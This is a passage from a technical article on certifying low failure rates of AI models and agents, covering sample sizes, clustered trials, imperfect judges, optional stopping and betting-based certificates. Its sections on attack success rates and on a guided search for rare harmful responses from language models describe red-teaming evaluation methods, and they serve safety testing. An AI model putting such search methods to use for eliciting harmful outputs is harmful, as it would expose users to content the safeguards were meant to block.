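    return prob_at_most(allowed_failures(n, alpha, eta), n, r)

pass_chance(299, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05)   # 0.74
```

Suppose a developer wants to compare three controllers, tolerates false admissions in up to 5% of runs, and sets δ = 0.05. Splitting δ equally gives each controller's bound a level of 0.0167. A plan that allows no failures takes 80 runs per controller, but a controller with a true rate of 1% would pass only 45% of the time. Its chance of passing rises to 80% with 153 runs and two failures allowed, and to 93% with 214 runs and four allowed. The 1% estimate should come from a pilot. If the true rate is higher, the test is still valid, but the controller is more likely to fail it.

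The number of trials needed depends mostly on the gap between the true failure rate and the limit. Priye and colleagues take a 10% limit, δ = 0.05 and a true rate of 5%, and calculate how many trials each group of inputs needs for an 80% chance of passing. A single group needs 179. If 50 groups share δ, each needs 450, and if 500 share it, each needs 600. But if the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. When a system is close to the limit, improving it may therefore take less work than testing it more.

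Comparing two systems also takes more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% harm rate, you need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

### What real systems could certify

Priye and colleagues applied exact bounds to four systems, each with a gate that releases an output only if a reliability score is high enough. They measured certified coverage, the share of cases the gate can release while its error bound stays within the limit. They tried each system with one bound for all outputs and with a separate bound for each category, such as a type of tool or a diagnosis. The overall δ was 0.10.

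| System | Correct without a gate | Categories | 20% limit, one bound | 20% limit, bound per category | 10% limit, one bound | 10% limit, bound per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by a language model | 83% | 4 | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation | 89% | 5 | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesion images | 86% | 7 | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% |
| Film recommendations | 76% | 18 | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% |

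The amount of data explains part of the difference, since the study had 753 records of tool calls and 8,000 of moderated comments. But the recommender also had 8,000 records, and with a bound for each genre it could certify only 4% of its cases at the stricter limit. More bounds don't always reduce coverage. With a 20% limit, dividing the recommendations into two groups raised coverage from 65% to 79%, because each group could have its own threshold. The study used one trained model for each system, so another model might give quite different figures.

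### Planning for 315 candidate rules

Gogulapati's image classifier needed 171 accepted images without an error because 315 candidate rules shared δ = 0.05. Each has a level of 0.05/315, and

ln(0.05/315) / ln(0.95) = 170.6

With 250 calibration images, the three scores based on the classifier's confidence each had a rule that accepted 178 images without an error. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.80%, just under the 5% limit.

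Under this plan, one error among the 178 accepted images would have put the bound above 5%. On the test images, the rule based on uncertainty was wrong in 46 of the 7,084 cases it accepted, or 0.65%. At that rate, a set of 178 accepted images would contain no errors only about 31% of the time. The three scores rank images almost identically, so they all succeeded largely through the same luck.

A shorter list of rules would have required fewer images. The 315 rules combine five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. Choosing one size in advance would have left 105 rules and required 150 images. Choosing one score in advance as well would have left 21 rules and required 118 images.

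A plan can easily overlook how many candidate thresholds will be tested. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses about 300 calibration cases to decide when a simple model may replace a complex one. With no bad replacements in 300 cases, the 90% upper bound is 0.76%, so the paper considers limits as low as 1% feasible. But its procedure tries thresholds from the loosest to the strictest and continues past failed tests until one passes. Fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failed test, so it doesn't justify using the full δ for each threshold. If all 300 scores are possible thresholds and share δ = 0.10 equally, a 1% limit requires 797 cases without a bad replacement instead of 230.

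### Trading trials against candidates, steps and cells

If a plan needs more trials than the developer can run, setting fewer bounds reduces the number needed. If no failures are allowed, halving the number of bounds reduces the trials needed for each remaining bound by about 0.69/α, which is 69 for a 1% limit and 14 for a 5% limit.

Dropping a controller saves much more than that, because each controller needs its own runs. With a 1% limit and δ = 0.05, five controllers need 459 failure-free runs each, or 2,295 in all. Two controllers need 736 in all, and one needs 299. It is therefore worth discarding weak controllers first, using a small pilot outside the calibration set.

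Steps that few runs reach add the most to the number of trials needed. Merging them with earlier steps, or bounding the failure rate of the whole run directly, reduces that number far more than any change in how δ is divided.

The number of trials in a cell is also random, so planning for the average is too optimistic. In an example from Priye and colleagues, a gate accepts half of all cases, never makes a mistake, and needs 29 accepted cases to certify a 10% limit. A developer who collects 58 cases will get 29 accepted cases on average, but the chance of getting at least that many is only 55%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 71 cases.

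Priye and colleagues also tested how much a developer can gain by merging groups. In simulations where the planner knew every group's true error rate, the best merging raised coverage by an average of 15.7 percentage points over merging into groups of equal size. When the planner estimated the rates from planning data, the gain fell to 0.5 points, because the planner often picked groupings that looked good by chance. In a separate set of simulations, proposing several groupings on one half of the planning data and choosing between them on the other half gained 6.0 points. But merging can combine groups that users want to keep apart. In a test on requests to a voice assistant, forbidding merges across 18 topic areas lowered coverage by 17 to 25 points.

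Dividing δ unevenly keeps the groups separate, but the gain is smaller. The best division added 3.8 points on average when the true rates were known, and 1.1 points when the planner had to estimate them.

### Failures too rare for plain sampling

A single 95% upper bound of 0.01% requires 29,956 trials without a failure. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026). If a system passes 2,100 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.14%, whether the true rate is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

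One remedy is to prove that most inputs can't cause a failure. If the remaining inputs make up a known share w of all use, the developer only has to sample from those, which reduces the number of trials by a factor of 1/w. With w = 1%, three billion trials become 30 million. Such proofs are rarely available for language models, so this method suits ordinary programs better.

Multiplying conditional bounds is a shortcut only if the developer already has a stock of wrong outputs from the system. If at most 1% of outputs are wrong and a check misses at most 1% of those, then at most 0.01% of outputs are wrong and get through. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the two bounds, each needs 368 trials without a failure. The trials for the second bound must all be wrong outputs from the same system, and a system that is wrong 1% of the time takes about 36,800 runs to produce that many.

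Kaur suggests using tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful output in 90% of its campaigns against an unsafe model, but in only 10% against an acceptable one. A single unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds towards the acceptable model by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, and harm rates of 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the acceptable one, the same shift would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output. The 90% and 10% rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the 90% rate on a model known to be unsafe. Each campaign counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains. The result helps to decide whether a model fits the unsafe or the acceptable description, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate in use.

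### Searching for rare harmful responses

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a search to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible responses therefore form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the token probabilities along it.

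The search works as follows:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. Average the tested model's internal activity for each set, and take the difference as a "harmful direction".
2. Score each partial response by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activity matches that direction.
3. Extend the partial response with the highest score by each of its most likely next tokens.
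4. Check each extension with an oracle, which can be a word list, a classifier or a person. If it is harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. Otherwise keep it for later.

Half of the computing budget goes to this search, and the other half to completing promising responses with the most likely tokens. The harmful branches don't overlap, so the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the true probability of harm. If the harmful direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the sum is lower, but still a valid lower bound. The bound has no sampling error, so it doesn't use any of δ.

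The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal activity. It also assumes that a response stays harmful once any part of it is harmful, and that the oracle judges harm correctly. In several of the experiments the oracle was a short list of forbidden words, so the bounds apply to whether those words appear, even in a response that also contains a warning.

Nazeri and colleagues evaluated the search on Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In four experiments on the first two, they compared it with plain sampling, allowing each method about 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found no harmful responses, so the exact lower bounds were zero, and the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28%. The search usually found some, and its highest lower bound for a prompt ranged from 3 in 100 trillion for Phi-4 to 1.3 in a million for Llama 3.2 3B. If the true rate were 1.3 in a million,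 sampling would take about 750,000 responses on average to produce a harmful one.

A lower bound above α proves that the model exceeds the limit for that prompt, but a lower bound below α doesn't prove that the model is within the limit, because the unexplored branches may contain much more harm. Nazeri and colleagues have not yet extended the method from single prompts to the whole range of prompts that users send. They also describe faster ways to estimate rare failure rates, such as sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. They note that these estimates have no guarantee, so a developer can use them to decide where to test but not as upper bounds in a release decision.

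## When the stated confidence is wrong

Even a correctly computed exact bound can fail far more often than η allows. The formula takes k and n as given, so it can't correct for trials that influence one another or for failures that nobody noticed.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists five assumptions that the international safety standard IEC 61508 makes when someone infers a failure rate from tests: the tests follow the same distribution as real use, the runs are independent, the tester can detect every failure, there are more than 100 tests, and none of them fails. The exact method doesn't need the last two assumptions, but it does need the first three. It also requires that the tester not stop because the results look good, and not revise the system between runs without counting the revisions.

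### Many attempts at few tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks 20 times each and never fails. If all 1,000 attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If attempts at the same task always have the same outcome, there are effectively only 50 trials, and the bound is 5.8%.

Using the wrong figure can make the stated confidence far too high. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the others. A random sample of 50 tasks has a 60.5% chance of containing none of the tasks it fails on. Whenever that happens, the developer reports a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, which is below the true failure rate of 1%.

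Most agents fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if attempts at the same task agree no more than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With m attempts at each task, N attempts carry roughly as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 50 tasks with 20 attempts each and no failures, this gives:

| ρ | Effective number of trials | Approximate 95% bound |
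|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 513 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

A developer who has recorded failures can check whether they cluster. Twenty failures on 20 different tasks suggest a small ρ, while 20 failures on one task suggest a large one. With no failures, the developer has no information about ρ and can't tell which row of the table applies.

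The usual correction for clustering also gives an error bar with no width after a perfect score. It adds a term to the standard error for every pair of questions in the same cluster, based on how far each result is from the average, and with a perfect score every result equals the average. In simulations with clustered questions, *Position* found that neither the ordinary nor the corrected intervals reached their stated coverage in small samples.

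The safe remedy is to count each task once. A developer can pick one attempt per task at random, or count a task as failed if any of its 20 attempts fails. The second method uses all the data and is valid, because the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is never lower than the chance of failing a single attempt. But it is very loose for an agent with occasional random failures. If each attempt independently fails 2% of the time, about a third of tasks will have at least one failure. Running 1,000 different tasks once each costs about the same as the original test and supports the 0.3% figure.

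### Failures that come in runs

Trials on different tasks can also be dependent if they run one after another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) reviews why software failures cluster in time. A failure can corrupt the software's internal state, which makes the next run more likely to fail. The inputs can also enter a region the software handles badly and stay there for a while, as when a self-driving car meets a sudden change in road conditions.

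A simple model of clustered failures uses the overall failure rate and the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose the overall rate is 1%, but 90% of failures are immediately followed by another. A new cluster begins after about one success in 990, so 299 trials in a row contain no failure 73% of the time, compared with 5% if trials were independent. If the developer knew about the 90%, the correct 95% upper bound after 299 clean trials would be 8.8% instead of 1%.

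Salako and Zhao's own method is Bayesian. An assessor states a few beliefs, such as how confident they are that the system meets its design target, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Assuming independence is harmless in some cases. In others, a clean record gives less confidence than a record with some failures, and an assessor who starts with too little confidence eventually loses more of it as successful tests accumulate. This may be because only a record with isolated failures can show that failures don't cluster. The results depend on the stated beliefs, so they can't be combined with exact bounds in one confidence budget.

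If there are enough failures, a developer can check for this kind of dependence by measuring how strongly each result predicts the next ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this over the next ten missions for 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition. The largest effect was equivalent to losing about 13% of the sample. They then assumed a loss of one third and recomputed their lower bounds on how often all the agents succeed. The largest change was for four copies of one model, where the bound fell from 41.2% to 38.5%.

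Resetting the system before every trial removes the effects of a corrupted state. Running the cases in random order on different days helps with drifting inputs and temporary faults at the model's provider. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran their whole campaign within about four hours, one condition after another, which they call a weakness of their design.

### Calibration cases that differ from use

A bound applies to cases drawn from the same source as the calibration set. Wang and colleagues state this assumption for CP-Agent, but their calibration problems come from the quarter before their test problems, so the two sets are not random draws from one pool.

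The results suggest that the difference matters. The agent with memory solved 100 of the 166 calibration problems with its first submission, but only 81 of the 167 later problems in the single-attempt test that Wang and colleagues treat as its counterpart. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The later problems may be harder, although some of the gap could be luck.

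They then run the same agent on ICPC-Eval, a different benchmark, without recalibrating it. Their certificate gives a lower bound of 25.4% on the chance of a clean success. On ICPC-Eval, the stopping rule would have ended every run at the first submission, which was correct for 22.0% of problems. Sampling error could explain a shortfall this small, but the certificate still guarantees nothing about ICPC-Eval, because none of the problems used for calibration came from that benchmark.

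The best remedy is a calibration set drawn from the cases the system will face. If only the mix of cases changes, a developer can adjust the bound instead. Bishop and Povyakalo showed how to do this for nuclear protection systems, which must respond to several kinds of incident. One such system, at the Sizewell B power station, went through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

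Suppose none of the tests fails. Let nᵢ be the number of tests of class i, pᵢ that class's share of real use, and qᵢ its failure rate. The chance of a clean record is at most e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …), so any failure rates that the test can't reject at level η satisfy

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/η)

The failure rate in use is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, and each term equals (pᵢ/nᵢ) · nᵢqᵢ. The total is therefore at most

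(largest pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/η)

If the tests are divided among the classes in the same proportions as real use, every pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the rule of three. Otherwise, the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use determines the bound.

In their example, 3,000 tests across five classes run without a failure, and only 6 of those tests are of the rarest class. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% if real use has the same mix. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the formula gives a bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of that class in advance would have kept the bound at 0.22%. Adding 300 tests of every class would have kept it at 0.1% for any class that grew by up to 10 percentage points.

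Reweighting can't correct for a class of tasks that was never tested. The developer has to assume that those tasks always fail, just as an empty cell gets an upper bound of 1. If new kinds of task make up 3% of use and the bound for the rest is 1%, the overall bound is 0.97 × 1% + 3%, or about 4%. The developer can watch for new kinds of task in early use by recording what share of tasks fit none of the calibration classes.

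### Attackers choose their inputs

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts from a fixed source. An attacker who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and may then be able to reuse it. The failure rate depends on the attacker's methods, which change after a release, so there is no fixed rate for the bound to cover.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate only has meaning for a stated threat model, which specifies the distribution of harmful goals, what counts as success, and what the attacker is allowed to do. Some studies count one attempt per goal, while others count a goal as reached if any of many attempts succeeds, so their rates estimate different things.

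A developer can still bound the success rate of a specified attack procedure that gets a fixed number of tries per goal. Each trial is one randomly chosen goal and all the tries at it. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker with more tries or a better procedure.

### Judges that miss failures

Language models often score the runs of other models. If the judge misses some failures, k is too small. Let p be the true failure rate, r the rate at which the judge flags runs, and s its sensitivity, the share of true failures that it flags. The flagged runs include at least the failures that the judge catches, so r ≥ s · p, and therefore

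p ≤ r / s

If the flagged rate r is at most 1% and the sensitivity s is at least 80%, the true failure rate p is at most 1% / 0.8 = 1.25%. With no false alarms, r = s · p, so dividing r by s gives p exactly. False alarms raise r, which makes the bound looser but can't make it false.

Both r and s have to come from data, so both need a share of δ. If the judge flags k of n runs and, in a separate test, catches c of m known failures, the bound is

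U(k, n, η₁) / L(c, m, η₂), with η₁ + η₂ ≤ δ

Suppose the judge flags none of 500 runs and catches 54 of 60 known failures. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the two bounds, the flagged rate is at most 0.74% and the sensitivity is at least 79.5%, so the failure rate is at most 0.92%. Without correcting for the judge's sensitivity, the developer would have reported a bound of 0.60%.

False alarms can make a judge useless for this purpose. CP-Agent's generated tests caught 40 of 51 wrong programs, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 67% on their sensitivity. But they also rejected 19 of 66 correct programs. With these tests as the judge, a developer would flag about 29% of the programs from an agent that was always right, and dividing by 67% would give a bound above 40% on that agent's failure rate.

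The known failures should come from the system under test, because a judge can be better at spotting one system's failures than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail under attack 50% of the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses. For the second system, the figures are 90% and 30%. The expected measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, even though the systems are equally safe.

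Checking a random sample of the runs that the judge passed can also find missed failures, but it saves little work. To show that at most 1% of these runs are failures, a person has to read 299 of them without finding one. Reading 299 runs chosen at random from all the runs, and finding no failures, would give a 1% bound without a judge.

### High agreement is not enough

Many researchers compare a judge with human raters on a small sample, report high agreement, and then treat its scores as correct. If only 1% of runs fail, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human rater 99% of the time but has zero sensitivity.

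Arawjo tested the practice in simulations that compared groups with no real difference between them, and measured agreement on pass-or-fail scores with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. At a kappa of 0.81, usually described as "almost perfect", tests on the judge's raw scores still showed a significant difference about 37% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

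This can mislead a careful researcher. In one real dataset, six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with human raters with a kappa of 0.66. The models' raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). Arawjo applied prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of human labels and includes the uncertainty of that estimate. With 30 labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant. Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

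These results concern comparisons of average scores, where a judge's bias towards one group can look like a real difference. The correction suits that purpose, but it relies on approximations and works poorly for rare failures, since 30 randomly chosen runs will usually contain no failure if the rate is 1%. For a bound on a low failure rate, it is more informative to measure the judge's sensitivity directly on known failures.

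### Stopping when the results look good

Adding trials until a system passes gives a bad system extra chances, as the earlier plan with stops at 45, 77 and 105 trials showed. The next table follows a system with a true failure rate just above 5% through a longer series of looks, each of which would be a valid 95% test of a 5% limit on its own:

| Look | Trials so far | Failures allowed | Chance that the system has passed |
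|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 4 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 208 | 5 | 12.6% |

The chance keeps growing with further looks. A reader can sometimes spot the practice from the sample size. One failure in exactly 93 trials is suspicious if no plan mentions 93, because 93 is the smallest sample that passes with one failure.

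The remedy of giving each look a share of δ also works when nobody knows how many looks there will be. If look j has level δ/(j(j + 1)), the levels never add up to more than δ, because 1/(j(j + 1)) equals 1/j − 1/(j + 1) and the terms cancel:

(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1

With δ = 0.05, the first four levels are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and 0.0025. The developer still has to fix the sample size for each look in advance, but may stop at any look.

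Widely spaced looks work best. With looks at 100, 200, 400 and 800 trials and no failures, the bound at the fourth look is 0.75%, compared with 0.37% for a single planned look at 800. A developer who looks after every trial is on the 1,000th look by trial 1,000, where the bound is 1.7% instead of the 0.3% that a single planned look would give.

### Betting against the system

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one after each trial, that are all correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Computing the bound after each trial j with an error probability of δ/(j(j + 1)) produces one, but betting methods usually give tighter bounds.

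To test whether the failure rate is below a limit r₀, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and picks a lower rate r₁ that they expect the system to have. Each success multiplies the stake by (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀), and each failure multiplies it by r₁/r₀. If the true rate is exactly r₀, the average multiplier is

(1 − r₀) · (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀) + r₀ · r₁/r₀ = (1 − r₁) + r₁ = 1

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, failures are more common and the developer loses on average. A result called Ville's inequality states that the chance of ever multiplying a stake by 1/δ in such a game is at most δ. The developer can therefore watch the stake after every trial and certify the system as soon as it reaches 1/δ.

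With a limit of 5%, an expected rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, each success multiplies the stake by 1.042 and each failure by 0.2. The stake reaches 20 after 73 successes without a failure, and every failure adds about 39 successes to the total needed. A fixed test needs only 59 clean trials, but it doesn't allow the developer to continue after a failure. In code:

```python
def certified_at(results, limit, expected, delta):
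    stake = 1.0
    for n, failed in enumerate(results, 1):
        if failed:
            stake *= expected / limit
        else:
            stake *= (1 - expected) / (1 - limit)
        if stake >= 1 / delta:
            return n
    return None
```

A poor guess for r₁ slows certification but doesn't affect its validity. To get a confidence sequence, the developer uses the same trials to run a separate bet against each possible limit. The upper bound at any time is the highest limit for which the bet's stake has never reached 1/δ.

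Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their version of this certificate on 8,000 simulated agents, all with a success rate exactly at the 80% limit. Each agent ran 500 missions. Across the six bet sizes they tried, the certificate wrongly passed at most 4.71% of agents, within the permitted 5%. The average time to certification ranged from about 15 to 404 missions, depending on the bet size. Those times come from the wrongly passed agents, so they don't show how long a good system would take.

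The certificate remains in force once issued. In one check, Bhardwaj and colleagues certified an agent at mission 14 and then gave it 340 failures in a row, and the certificate was not revoked. This is mathematically correct, because the 5% limit applies to the chance of ever issuing a false certificate. Anyone using the agent should still conclude from 340 failures that the certificate was false or that the agent has changed.

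The betting method allows trials to depend on one another, as long as a bad system's chance of success on the next trial never rises above the limit, whatever happened before. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues that breaks this condition, a coin toss decides whether an agent succeeds on every mission or fails on every mission, and the limit is a 50% success rate. After eight successes, a bet that gains 50% each time has grown to 25.6 times its starting value, so the agent gets a certificate half the time instead of 5% of the time. Twenty attempts at one task can behave the same way, so this method also needs new tasks.

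### Versions that nobody counted

The stated confidence holds when developers choose among controllers declared in advance and divide δ among them. But they often test a version, read its failures, fix the prompt and test again. Each revision counts as another controller, even if the final report mentions only one.

Even if each version is tested on new problems, the best one may have scored well only by luck. Reusing the same problems is worse. If the first version fails on 8 of 100 problems, the developer can add instructions that fix only those eight. The second version then passes all 100, which gives an upper bound of 2.95% on its failure rate, but it still fails 8% of the time on new problems.

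Dividing δ by two doesn't repair this, because the second version wasn't on a list fixed in advance. It is better to use new problems for each revision and give version j the level δ/(j(j + 1)), as with repeated looks. With δ = 0.05 and 100 trials without a failure, the fifth version has an upper bound of 6.2% on its failure rate.

CP-Agent's written specification guards against this kind of silent redesign, but leaves doubt about how many memories were compared. Wang and colleagues list a single memory, fixed before calibration, but elsewhere they describe building candidate memories from the older problems and choosing one with the calibration set. If they compared ten memories for the fifth controller, they had 14 controllers rather than five. Counting all 14 would raise the bound only slightly, from 4.5% to 5.1% for 166 active runs without a false admission.

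The labels used to tune a judge must also be different from those used to measure its sensitivity. If someone adjusts the judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with the human labels, those labels will then understate the judge's errors. Arawjo compares this practice to p-hacking.

The system can also change without the developer choosing to change it, for example when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against software that silently carries a certificate over to the new model. Developers can detect such changes by recording the exact model version and a fingerprint of all prompts and settings with every run, as long as the provider reports its versions accurately.

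### Checking a published bound

These errors can add up. Suppose a report gives a 95% bound of 0.3%, based on no failures in 1,000 runs, but the runs cover only 50 tasks, the judge that scored them caught 54 of 60 known failures, and 3% of real use involves kinds of task missing from the test. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the task count and the judge's sensitivity, the bound is 7.1% for the 50 tasks, 8.9% after correcting for failures the judge may have missed, and 11.7% after also allowing for the missing kinds of task.

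Someone judging a published bound can work through these checks:

1. Find k, n and η, and recompute the bound. If the report gives several bounds, add up their levels and compare the total with δ.
2. Count the distinct tasks. If there are fewer tasks than trials, recompute the bound with one trial per task.
3. Compare the source, date and mix of the calibration cases with real use. For cases of a kind that the developer never tested, assume that all of them fail.
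4. If people can choose inputs to cause failures, look for the attack procedure and the number of tries. Without them, the rate describes ordinary use only.
5. Ask who or what scored the runs, and how many known failures from this system the judge caught. A figure for overall agreement is not a substitute.
6. Look for a dated plan that fixes the sample size or the rule for stopping.
7. Ask how many versions, thresholds and judge prompts the developer tried on the calibration set, including the abandoned ones. If the developer wrote any of them after seeing the results, ask for a test on new data.
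8. Check that the model version, prompts and settings in use match those in the calibration log.
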